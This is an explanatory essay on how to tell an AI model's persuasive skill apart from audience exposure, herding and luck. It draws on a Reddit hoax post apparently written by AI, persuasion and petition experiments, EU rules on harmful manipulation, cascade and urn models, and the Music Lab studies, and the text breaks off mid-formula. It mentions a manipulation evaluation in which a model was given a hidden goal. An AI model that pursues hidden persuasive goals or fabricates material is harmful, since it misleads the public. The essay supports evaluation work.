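# Separating AI persuasive skill from social amplification and luck in real-world success

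## What has to be separated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of the posts, advertisements, petitions and replies that people read online. Some of these texts collect many votes, shares, signatures or converts. That success alone doesn't measure how persuasive the model is, because it can also come from a website showing the text to many people, from people copying each other's choices, or from luck. Social scientists worked on separating these causes in markets for songs and on news sites long before AI wrote any of the content. AI developers and regulators now face the same problem, because they need to know how much of a success to credit to the model.

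### One post, several possible causes

In early January 2026, a new account on Reddit, a site where users vote posts up or down, published a long confession that turned out to be a hoax. The poster claimed to be a software engineer at a food delivery company that secretly gave its drivers a "desperation score" and offered worse-paid orders to the most desperate. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the post collected 86,000 upvotes and reached the site's front page, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views. As proof, the poster sent a reporter an employee badge made with Google's Gemini. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) described the post itself as apparently AI-generated.

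Very few posts by human writers get anywhere near 86,000 votes. Why did this one?

One possible cause of the post's success is its text, which was fluent and specific and fitted what many readers already suspected of delivery apps, some of which have a real record of taking drivers' tips and evading regulators. The account had no following, but its whistleblower persona may have lent the post authority. Timing may also have helped, since the post went up over a holiday weekend. Another possible cause is exposure, meaning how many people see a message and which people they are. Much of the exposure came from the front page and from other people's posts on X. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, added to it by sharing a screenshot to denounce the practice (Fortune, 2026). Readers may also have copied one another, since anyone who arrived late saw an enormous vote count and more than a thousand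 paid awards from other users before forming a view. Finally, chance may have played a part, because the post might have sunk within the hour if its first few dozen readers had been a slightly different group.

All of these causes affected the same post during the same weekend, and nobody can rerun that weekend without one of them, so the vote total could have come from a brilliant text or a fairly ordinary one.

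More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. In *Machines in the Crowd*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector of machine-written text over about nine million long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024. They compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of machine-written and human-written comments within the same forum and month. The machine-written comments did about as well, and in a few cases better. The comparison controls for forum and month, but not for how many people saw each comment, how early it appeared in the thread, or what score it already had when most readers reached it. Two comments could therefore get the same score even if one was more persuasive, because fewer people saw it or the other had a better position.

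### Exposure times response

The simplest way to take a success apart is to write it as a product:

success = number of people who see the message × share of them who respond

Suppose post A persuades 10% of its viewers and post B persuades 5%. If a website shows A to 1,000 people and B to 10,000, A persuades 100 people and B persuades 500. Someone who saw only these totals would wrongly conclude that B is the more persuasive post.

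Dividing the total by the number of viewers helps where a platform publishes view counts, but it does not isolate persuasive skill. The response share still depends on who the viewers are. A post that persuades 10% of a sympathetic audience may persuade almost nobody in a hostile one. The share can also depend on herding, which means that some people vote for a post because others have. Those votes would disappear if the vote count were hidden.

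Exposure depends on earlier success, because many sites give popular items a better position and because people forward what they like. Suppose two equally persuasive posts, each with a true response share of 5%, are each shown to 1,000 people. On average each gets 50 votes, but a gap of ten or more will arise by chance about one time in three. Say the first gets 55 and the second 45. The site then allocates 10,000 more views in proportion to votes so far, giving 5,500 to the first post and 4,500 to the second. At the same 5%, these views bring in 275 and 225 votes, for totals of 330 and 270. The chance gap of 10 votes has grown to 60 through unequal exposure, even though the posts are equally persuasive and no voter copied another.

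This is a small case of cumulative advantage, in which early success raises the chance of later success. Sinan Aral, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told MIT News that a high score may have snowballed from earlier votes or the item may simply be good, and that in most circumstances an observer cannot tell which. Researchers could observe the snowballing in the Music Lab experiments, which ran several copies of one song market side by side.

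### Persuasive capability is a comparison

A measure of the model's own contribution has to exclude other causes of success, such as social amplification and luck. Persuasive capability is how much a model's messages change what people think or do, compared with a stated alternative, when exposure is equal and no one sees others' reactions. The alternative can be no message, a human's message, or another model's message, and the result depends a good deal on which is used.

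In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then asked them to rate it again. Another group had a neutral chat about a non-political topic. In a second study, they also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match a human's speed and message length.

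| Alternative | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Neutral chat | about 13 |
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| AI held to human message length and speed | 4.2 |

"AI moves opinion by 13 points" and "AI beats the best debaters by less than 5" would both be fair reports of this work. The first figure adds the laypeople's own effect of 4.7 points to the AI's lead over them. Readers can't compare a figure with others unless the report names the alternative it was measured against.

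Comparing a model with a strong alternative can even make its measured effect negative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) compared conversations with a model against static information cards that already leaned towards one side. In most of the tests on public policy and finance, the model changed more beliefs than the cards did. On health, a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs, though it might well have looked persuasive compared with no material at all.

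### Counterfactuals and random assignment

A message's effect on a reader is the difference between what she thinks after reading it and what she would have thought if she had not read it. Nobody can observe the second of these, called the counterfactual, once she has read the message.

Random assignment avoids this problem for groups. The researcher assigns messages at random, so neither readers' interests nor a ranking algorithm affects who receives which one. Apart from the message, the groups then differ only by chance, and the average outcome in one group can be used to estimate what the other group's average would have been with the same message. With enough people, the chance differences become small, and researchers can bound them statistically.

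In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), for example, 7,996 readers gave their positions on five political propositions, before and after reading one paragraph per proposition. For each reader, two paragraphs came from human writers, two came from writers with AI assistance, and one was about an unrelated topic such as coral reefs or lighthouses. The researchers decided who read what, so a paragraph's quality could not affect how many people read it. The off-topic paragraph shows how much positions change merely from answering the same question twice.

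### Direct and total effects

This reasoning works as long as one person's message does not alter another person's outcome. Online it often does: people forward things, argue about them and leave votes for others to see. Statisticians call this interference, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) traces the usual set of definitions for it to work by Halloran and Struchiner in 1995. Two of the definitions matter most here, and *Detecting Treatment Interference under the K-Nearest-Neighbors Interference Model* (2022) gives both in plain form. The average direct effect is the average change in a person's outcome when only that person's treatment changes and everyone else's stays fixed. The average total effect compares a world where everybody receives the treatment with a world where nobody does. If y(own, others) is a person's outcome given their own treatment and everyone else's, with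 1 for the message and 0 for the alternative, then:

direct effect = average of y(1, others fixed) − y(0, others fixed)

total effect = average of y(1, all 1) − y(0, all 0)

The direct effect of a post is its effect on the people who see it without amplification from visible counts, sharing or ranking by popularity. The total effect includes that amplification. For example, an appeal read in private might get 5 more people in every 100 to sign a petition than the alternative would. In a town where everyone can see the signature count and pass the appeal on, it might get 12 more in every 100. The direct effect is then 5 percentage points, the total effect is 12, and the difference comes from people influencing each other. That difference can also be negative, if the appeal provokes a public rebuttal.

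*Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) defines an indirect effect as the effect of one person's treatment on other people's outcomes. Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect, because the size of a direct effect can depend on what everyone else has received. For example, a message may have little effect on someone whose friends have all repeated it already. The effect an evaluator should report depends on the harm in question.

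### Engagement, belief and action

So far "respond" has covered engagement, changed beliefs and changed actions. Engagement means likes, votes, clicks, comments and shares. A changed action is something a person does, such as signing, donating or voting, that they would not have done otherwise. A person can upvote a post without being persuaded of anything, because it is funny or because they already agreed with it.

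Engagement can be a legitimate outcome to measure. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) measured it in a controlled experiment on donation appeals, where AI-written posts drew slightly more engagement than human-written ones, by a fifth of a standard deviation. That result cannot replace a measure of money given. Measures of spread have the same limit. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, for example, ranks influence operations by how far they travel between communities and platforms. The Reddit study in which AI accounts argued with unwitting users relied instead on users' own statements that a comment had changed their view.

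Changing people's attitudes also has to be separated from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with 14,779 UK adults about real petitions, and counted a signature only if the person completed the form on a separate website. In their second study, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a neutral chat. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, these estimates are imprecise (an ordinary 95% interval around the first runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5), so they do not prove that the two effects are unrelated. The results for individual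 strategies are more informative, because packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes and the worst of eight ways to get a signature. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

These participants were paid to sit through the conversation. The researchers suggest that outside a survey, the main bottleneck may be getting people's attention, which is the exposure term in the product above.

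Evidence from a live site also supports this. In 2023 the petition platform Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions with an OpenAI model, and the United States, Great Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this gap to compare trends between the countries. Independent raters judged that petitions from writers with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive. But the petitions were no more likely to receive a comment within 30 days (a change of −2.5 percentage points, with an interval from −6.4 to 1.3) or to reach ten signatures. Perhaps what raters consider persuasive differs from what makes people sign. The first ten signatures may also depend on whom the petitioner knows, or the gains may have cancelled out because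 every writer in a country got the tool at once and competed for the same signers.

### Why evaluators need the distinction

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires signatories to assess "harmful manipulation", the risk that a model helps someone achieve a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. The target may be a large part of the public or a few people who make important decisions. The Commission announced that its AI Office would begin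 enforcing the Act's rules for the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers must address.

Akbulut and colleagues read the Act and the Code as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. That reading fits the Act's outright ban, which applies only to practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It fits the Code less well, since the Code's entry on manipulation counts "significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion" as part of the risk. The Code's drafters also treat capability and reach separately. Their list of what can contribute to a systemic risk has one item for risk that grows with a model's capabilities and another for risk that grows with the model's reach. They also put the number of users in a different list from the capability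 to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

A developer who measured persuasive capability by counting votes on a model's posts would mix the two. The chapter also calls for evaluations with internal validity, and lists controlling for confounding variables as one way to demonstrate it. For a public vote count, these include the audience, the ranking algorithm and earlier votes.

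## How models explain success without better quality

Earlier votes can change later ones even among sensible people who have no wish to conform. A reader who isn't sure whether a post is true may reasonably treat other people's votes as evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models what happens when everyone reasons this way.

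### Information cascades

In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new product. Adopting is a good idea either for everyone or for no one, with even odds at the start. Each person has an equally reliable private clue about which is true, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues.

Suppose that adopting is in fact right, and that each clue is right two times in three.

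1. The first person has only her own clue, so she follows it.
2. The second person can infer the first person's clue from her choice. If his own clue agrees, he does the same as her. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he flips a coin.
3. If the first two people made the same choice, the third copies them whatever her own clue is, because their two choices outweigh it. If they made different choices, those cancel out and she is in the same position as the first person.

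Once the third person copies regardless of her clue, the fourth learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same evidence she did, so he copies too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people ignore what they privately know and follow the choices before them.

The first person adopts with probability 2/3. The second then adopts with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6, so a correct cascade begins after two people with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. If the first person rejects (probability 1/3), the second also rejects with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, so a wrong cascade begins with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, no cascade has begun, and the next two people face the same odds. Correct cascades therefore outnumber wrong ones 5 to 2, so 2/7 of all histories (about 29%) end on the worse option.

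Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, and even a crowd of a million does little better. If 101 of the same people had each followed their own clue without seeing the others' choices, their majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times.

Cascades also start quickly. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 0.05%, and it stays below 0.1% even when the clues are barely more accurate than a coin flip. In this model, a very large count usually depends on the opinions of a few people.

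*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, and everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private clues in favour of B, but the one person whose clue favours A chooses first. The second person's clue cancels out the first person's, so she goes by the initial odds and picks A. She would have picked A with either clue, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He therefore faces the same decision she did and also picks A, as does everyone after him.

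If the second person had followed her own clue, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee concludes that a large population can do better on average if the first few people cannot see each other's choices. Reddit moderators can do something similar by hiding the scores of new comments for a time.

A cascade depends on so little information that a small amount of news can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public clue can do this even if it is slightly less reliable than a single person's private clue, however many people have already followed. With clues that are right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades are correct. If about ten public clues also come out over 1,000 decisions, 98% are correct by the end. When people conform for the sake of conforming, however, a larger crowd is harder to move. Whether online popularity corrects itself is an empirical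 question.

### The Pólya urn

Another model leaves out reasoning. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Votes follow the same process if two identical posts start with one vote each and each new voter picks a post with probability equal to its share of the votes so far. Either herding or unequal exposure could produce this rule.

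After one voter, one post leads 2–1. The leader gets the next vote with probability 2/3, so after two voters the scores 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 each have probability 1/3. After three voters there are four possible scores, each with probability 1/4, and the possible scores remain equally likely after any number of votes. In the long run, each post's share of the votes settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100% (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*).

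Each post therefore has a one in four chance of ending with at least three quarters of the votes, so in half of all runs, one of the two identical posts beats the other by at least three to one. In a fifth of runs, one gets at least 90%. If 1,000 voters each flipped a fair coin instead, a three-to-one result would practically never happen.

The earliest votes matter most. A theorem in *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the distribution of final shares for any starting score. A one-vote lead gives a 75% chance of finishing ahead at 2–1, but only a 53% chance at 101–100.

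With more posts, the most popular one can stand out even though all of them are identical. *Weighing the "Heaviest" Polya Urn* (2014) shows that the most popular of *d* identical items gets an average share that scales like (log *d*)/*d*. For 100 posts, that is about 5% of all votes, or five times the average post's share.

These results depend on a post's chance of getting the next vote being exactly proportional to the votes it already has. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes what happens otherwise. If the chance rises with the square of the post's votes, one post eventually gets every further vote. If it rises with the square root, identical posts end up with equal shares.

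Pemantle describes another variant, in which each draw also adds a few balls of the other colour. The shares then always return to one half eventually, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour for every one of the other. The same is true if some voters ignore the scores and choose at random. But the return can be very slow. If one voter in ten chooses at random, a post's lead in vote share halves, on average, only each time the total number of votes grows about a thousandfold, and most posts lose their audience long before that.

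### Superstars

Quality can produce lopsided results too. According to Adler's *Stardom and Talent* (2005), the economist Sherwin Rosen argued in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that superstars are more talented than their rivals, but that the gap in success is far larger than the gap in talent.

A small difference in quality can produce a large difference in success when people don't regard a slightly worse performer as a full replacement for a better one, and when serving one more customer costs the performer very little. A slightly better song can reach everyone who wants it, whereas a surgeon has time for only so many patients. Suppose 1,000 people compare two explanations of a tax rule without copying each other, and all find the same one a little clearer. That explanation gets all 1,000 readers.

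Sharing can similarly magnify small differences. If each reader of post A brings in 0.9 further readers on average, every initial reader leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 readers in total. If each reader of post B brings in 0.99, the total is 100. Post B is 10% better at getting people to share it but gets ten times the audience. Here the text does cause B's success, but comparing audience sizes greatly exaggerates how much better it is.

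Economists disagree about how well Rosen's account works. Perri (2012) argues in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings, and that superstars also appear in markets without Rosen's conditions. Adler's rival explanation doesn't require any difference in talent. People enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the artist with others, so someone who is slightly better known at the start can attract more and more fans and become a star.

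### Why a skewed distribution cannot decide

On most sites a few posts get a large share of the votes and the rest get very few. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, point out that very skewed success is consistent with positive feedback, but also with hidden traits whose effect on success grows faster than the traits themselves. The skew alone therefore doesn't prove that herding occurred or that the top posts are much better than the others.

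The urn shows how complete the overlap can be. Two hypothetical sites each have thousands of pairs of posts, and a few hundred people vote on each pair, one after another. On the first site, the two posts in each pair are identical and voters follow the urn rule. On the second, voters don't copy each other, but the posts differ in appeal. The share of readers who prefer the first post might be 95% in one pair and 40% in another, with every percentage equally common.

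Both sites produce the same distribution of vote shares and the same patterns in the order of the votes. Under the urn rule, the sequences AAB, ABA and BAA each have probability 1/12, so a run of early votes for one post is no more likely than the same votes spread out. Pemantle gives the general result that, once the final share is known, the votes look exactly like independent choices made at a fixed rate. No statistical test on these data can distinguish the two sites, however many pairs it covers.

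Running the same pair of posts again with new voters would distinguish the two sites. A post that got 75% of the votes would get about 75% again on the site with real differences in appeal, but it could get any share on the site with the urn rule.

### The top post is partly the luckiest

People usually study a successful AI-written post because it succeeded, so the post is more likely to have had good luck. Suppose 1,000 posts each get a score equal to skill plus luck, where the two are independent, follow bell curves and have the same standard deviation. The top post will score about 4.6 standard deviations of skill above the average, and on average half of that comes from skill. If someone could publish the post again under fresh conditions, it would be expected to score about 2.3 above the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If luck's standard deviation is three times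 that of skill, the top post scores about 10 above the average, and only about 1 of that comes from skill.

In this example a higher score still means higher expected skill, but that can fail when early results affect later ones. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which players differ in skill and in how strongly one result carries over to the next. The game had five million simulated players and 50 rounds, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site.

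A simple version with two players shows why the top can mislead. Player A succeeds in 90% of rounds, and earlier results make no difference. A wins all 50 rounds about 0.5% of the time. Player B has a skill of only 50%, but after the first round 99% of B's chance depends on the previous result and 1% on skill. B therefore wins the first round half the time and then follows each win with another 99.5% of the time, which gives a perfect record in 39% of games. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of player, nearly everyone with a perfect record is a B. (B is just as likely to lose all 50 rounds, so complete failure is weak evidence about skill as well.)

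In the full model, players just below the top have the highest expected skill. Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern among 8,297 acts on the US Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single, while acts that had reached places 22 to 30 did best next time. This fits the model, but the next single is a different song with different competition, so the data don't show how the same hit would do a second time. In Liu and Tsay's model of academic citations, moderately high results, rather than the highest, tend to come from mediocre work with a lucky start.

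The number and variety of attempts also affect how well the best one does. If one model writes 1,000 posts with an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its best post will score about 3.2. If another model's 1,000 posts are half a point worse on average but vary twice as much, its best will score about 6. Liu and Tsay trace this to a 1991 model by James March, in which, with enough competitors, the winner is likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. Someone who publishes thousands of AI-written posts can expect a few to do very well, but those few are poor evidence about the rest.

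More careful selection doesn't necessarily remove the effect of luck. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) studies an organisation that tries to pick the abler of two competitors from noisy results. Even the best possible procedure favours whoever did well early, so the effect of early luck persists. A ranking algorithm designed only to find the best posts might also favour those that did well early. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) shows that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and then fall as selection continues.

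### How well a social media feed fits

| Model | What it assumes | Does a feed fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | People choose in turn, want the same thing, and see others' choices but not their reasons | Partly: counts are visible, but tastes differ and comments give reasons |
| Pólya urn | The next vote goes to each post in proportion to its votes so far | Loosely: rankings also use a post's age and the user's interests |
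| Superstar | People can compare the options, and extra copies cost almost nothing | Half: copies are nearly free, but users see few of the alternatives |
| Selection of winners | There are many attempts, luck affects the results, and people look at the top | Yes |

Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people in the cascade model need not see the whole history of decisions, because the number of adoptions minus rejections is enough. A Reddit score is close to that number, although it omits readers who scroll past without voting. The model also doesn't require decisions to follow a strict order.

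The assumption that people want the same thing is harder to meet. It is reasonable for a post like the delivery-app hoax, where most readers presumably wanted to know whether the story was true, but not for a joke or a petition that half the audience opposes.

Banerjee adds that this kind of herding disappears when choices reveal everything the chooser knows. A long reply explaining why the post must be fake reveals much more than an upvote does, so a thread with good comments may be less prone to cascades than one would expect from its vote count.

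The main difficulty with the urn model is its proportional rule. Van de Rijt and colleagues describe how Change.org places popular petitions on its homepage and in a "Popular" list, but only above a threshold far higher than the 59 signatures they could give a petition. Extra signatures don't improve a petition's placement until it reaches that threshold, when its exposure jumps. The half-of-all-runs figure therefore can't forecast results on a real site, where feedback may be weaker than the urn's at first and much stronger later.

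The superstar model also doesn't account for limited exposure. In the model, the better item wins because customers can find it, but on a feed the ranking algorithm determines which few posts a user can compare.

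## Experiments with parallel copies of one market

In a project called Music Lab, three researchers at Columbia University ran parallel copies of a music market on their own website, each with different people, which nobody can do with a weekend of voting on Reddit. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports that 14,341 people took part, choosing among 48 songs.

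### The Music Lab design

The songs had to be unknown so that their fame elsewhere would not affect the results. The researchers took a random sample of bands from a music-hosting site, left out those that toured widely or drew many visitors to their pages, and asked the rest for a song. A student-radio DJ and the music editor of Bolt, a website for teenagers, recognised none of the bands. Asking the participants which bands they had heard of was less informative, because 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up.

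Most participants were young Americans who came from Bolt. Participants picked a song from a menu, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. They listened to fewer than four songs on average.

The site assigned a fifth of the participants at random to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest evenly among eight parallel worlds, where people also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, and nobody saw the counts from another world.

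The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the grid experiment, 7,149 people saw the songs in three columns, in a new random order for each participant. In the ranked-list experiment, with 7,192 people, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in one column with the most downloaded at the top, while those in the independent condition still saw them in a random order. The ranked list is closer to a social media feed, but it also puts popular songs where people look first, so its results combine herding with unequal exposure.

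### Measuring appeal, inequality and unpredictability

The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of all downloads in the independent condition. Participants in that condition could not copy each other, and the songs appeared in random order, so none had a better position on average. However, the measure reflects the taste of one audience, so Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, preferred the word "appeal". The measure also depends on the names of the song and the band, since people chose what to hear from the names alone. A good song could score badly because of a dull title, and a dull headline could hurt a good post in the same way.

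Two further measures describe what happens in the worlds. The Gini coefficient measures inequality within one world. If *m*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of all downloads and there are *S* songs, then, counting each pair of songs once:

G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all pairs of songs) / S

G is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song gets everything. Unpredictability compares the same song across worlds:

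uᵢ = average of |song i's share in one world − its share in another| over all pairs of worlds

U = average of uᵢ over all songs

With eight worlds there are 28 pairs. A small example has three songs and three worlds:

| Song | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Average difference between worlds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 60% | 20 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 30% | 20 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

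Every world has the same inequality, with a Gini coefficient of G = (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0.33. Unpredictability is (20 + 20 + 0)/3, or about 13 percentage points. Someone who saw only World 1 would call A the clear winner and couldn't know that B won elsewhere. If A had won 60% to 30% in all three worlds, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.33, but unpredictability would be zero. Comparing parallel worlds can therefore distinguish between the two explanations for a skewed distribution.

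Shares differ a little between any two groups by chance, even if nobody copies. To find out how much, the researchers put about 1,400 people in the independent condition, twice as many as in each world. They split these people at random into two halves, compared the two, and repeated this 1,000 times.

### What happened to the songs

Social influence raised both inequality and unpredictability. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, give the averages:

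| Experiment | What people saw | Gini coefficient | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | No counts | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Grid | Counts | 0.35 | 0.008 |
| Ranked list | No counts, random order | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Ranked list | Counts, most popular first | 0.51 | 0.013 |

The unpredictability figures look small because 48 songs share the market, so the average song gets 2.1% of downloads. In the ranked-list experiment, a song's share differed by about 1.3 percentage points between two worlds, or about 60% of the average song's share.

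The differences between the worlds and the independent condition were larger than chance would explain (p < 0.01 in both experiments). The evidence that ranking made success less predictable than counts alone did is weaker. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the ranked-list experiment, but p was about 0.06. The two experiments also had different mixes of participants, with 36% female in the grid experiment and 74% in the ranked-list experiment.

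The download counts mainly affected which songs people listened to. Salganik and Watts report that when songs appeared in a grid, people had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song at the time and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. When songs appeared in a ranked list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%. Krumme and colleagues found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

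Appeal still affected success, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Averaging over several worlds removed much of the luck. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of each experiment, the averages from the two experiments correlated at 0.93.

The songs with the most appeal were the least predictable in market share. In an unequal market, first place gets far more downloads than fifth. Suppose first place brings 15% of downloads and fifth place 5%. A strong song that moves between those places varies by ten percentage points, while a weak song that moves between 35th and 45th place might only go from 0.8% to 0.4%. Songs of middling appeal were the least predictable in rank, because many of them had almost the same share and a few downloads could move one up or down many places. The same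 reasoning suggests that the exact size of a hit is poor evidence of how good it is, since a strong post could get three times as many votes in one run as in another.

Salganik and colleagues noted that, unlike real markets, theirs had no advertising, critics or media coverage. People took part only once, could not share opinions and had few songs to choose from. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets. Some participants may have talked to people in other worlds, although the researchers excluded data where they suspected this. Such conversations would have made the worlds more alike, so the measured unpredictability is more likely too low than too high.

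They also guessed that songs closer in quality would produce less inequality but more unpredictability, though they did not test this. The guess could matter for AI-written posts, because a hundred posts that one model writes from one prompt may well be closer in quality than 48 songs by different bands. Their ranking would then depend more on luck.

### The same songs with another audience

Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated web study. This group was older, more male and more international than the original one. The repeat had only two influence worlds, plus an independent condition.

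The new participants listened to about twice as many songs and liked them less, downloading after 17% of listens, compared with 40% for the earlier participants. Their tastes also differed, with the songs' independent shares correlating at only 0.37 between the two audiences. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier ranked-list worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

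Even so, visible popularity had much the same effect on the market as a whole. Inequality was about as high as before, and success was again less predictable than in the independent condition. Unpredictability was lower than in the earlier ranked-list experiment, perhaps because people who try more songs are less likely to miss the good ones. This comparison is rough, though, because two worlds provide only one pair.

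Having two audiences also let the researchers compare ways of predicting each song's market share. For one of the original ranked-list worlds, guessing 1/48 for every song gave a total error of 0.77. Using the songs' independent shares among the same kind of audience cut the error to 0.65, a reduction of 16%. Using their actual success in a world with the other audience cut it by only 2%. For a world with the new audience, independent shares reduced the error by 38%, while success with the original audience made the prediction 3% worse than guessing 1/48.

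Salganik and Watts call these comparisons suggestive, and the difference in tastes must explain part of the result. Still, the comparisons imply that an AI-written post's vote total on one forum may poorly predict its total on another. They also show that an evaluator could know from a perfect pre-test exactly how persuasive each message is and still be unable to predict most of what happens in a single run.

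### Political parties that swap sides

People may copy one another easily on songs because little depends on the choice. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two parallel-world experiments on political opinions, which recruited 4,581 US Democrats and Republicans. Each experiment had eight influence worlds and two independent ones.

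In the simpler experiment, 2,271 people said whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and licensed jurors. In the influence worlds, each person first saw which party's members had been more likely to agree so far. Their answer updated this information for the next person.

The parties did not differ significantly on any issue in the independent worlds, but the average gap between them was more than twice as large in the influence worlds. For 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more supportive party in some influence worlds and Republicans in others. For example, most Democrats supported a statement about student character in one world while most Republicans opposed it, and the reverse happened in four other worlds. Between any two influence worlds, the party more likely to agree with a statement changed 49% of the time, about as often as would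 be expected by chance.

The first ten people to answer had a large effect. The party gap among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the independent worlds was a weaker predictor, although the paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

A pollster who saw only one of these worlds would have found a clear partisan divide and could easily have attributed it to ideology. If someone had been posting AI-written arguments there, observers might have attributed the divide to those arguments.

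The second experiment shows that this result depends on what people pay attention to. Before giving their own opinion, its 2,310 participants chose an explanation for their party's position and then predicted which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100. These extra tasks seem to have drawn attention to the statements themselves. People followed the earlier answers less, and opinion in the independent worlds now predicted the outcome better than the first ten people's answers did (0.69 against 0.42).

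The design also made reversals more likely than they would be on many real issues. The researchers picked statements on which few people had a firm view. Participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a tiny lead looked the same as a huge one. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) links lasting reversals to people reacting to the mere fact that one side is ahead.

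### Populations of language models

Developers increasingly use language models to rate messages or to stand in for a human audience. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated Music Lab with 13 models instead of people to test whether models also herd.

The experiment used 168,480 simulated participants, or agents, each with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. The 48 songs came from Suno, an AI music generator, and agents saw only the titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song.

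Every model had its own independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. In eight of the influence worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, the titles were also ranked by that number (strong influence).

To measure how far a world moved from independent judgment, the researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*ᵢ is a song's share of recommendations in an influence world and *q*ᵢ is its share in the independent world, then:

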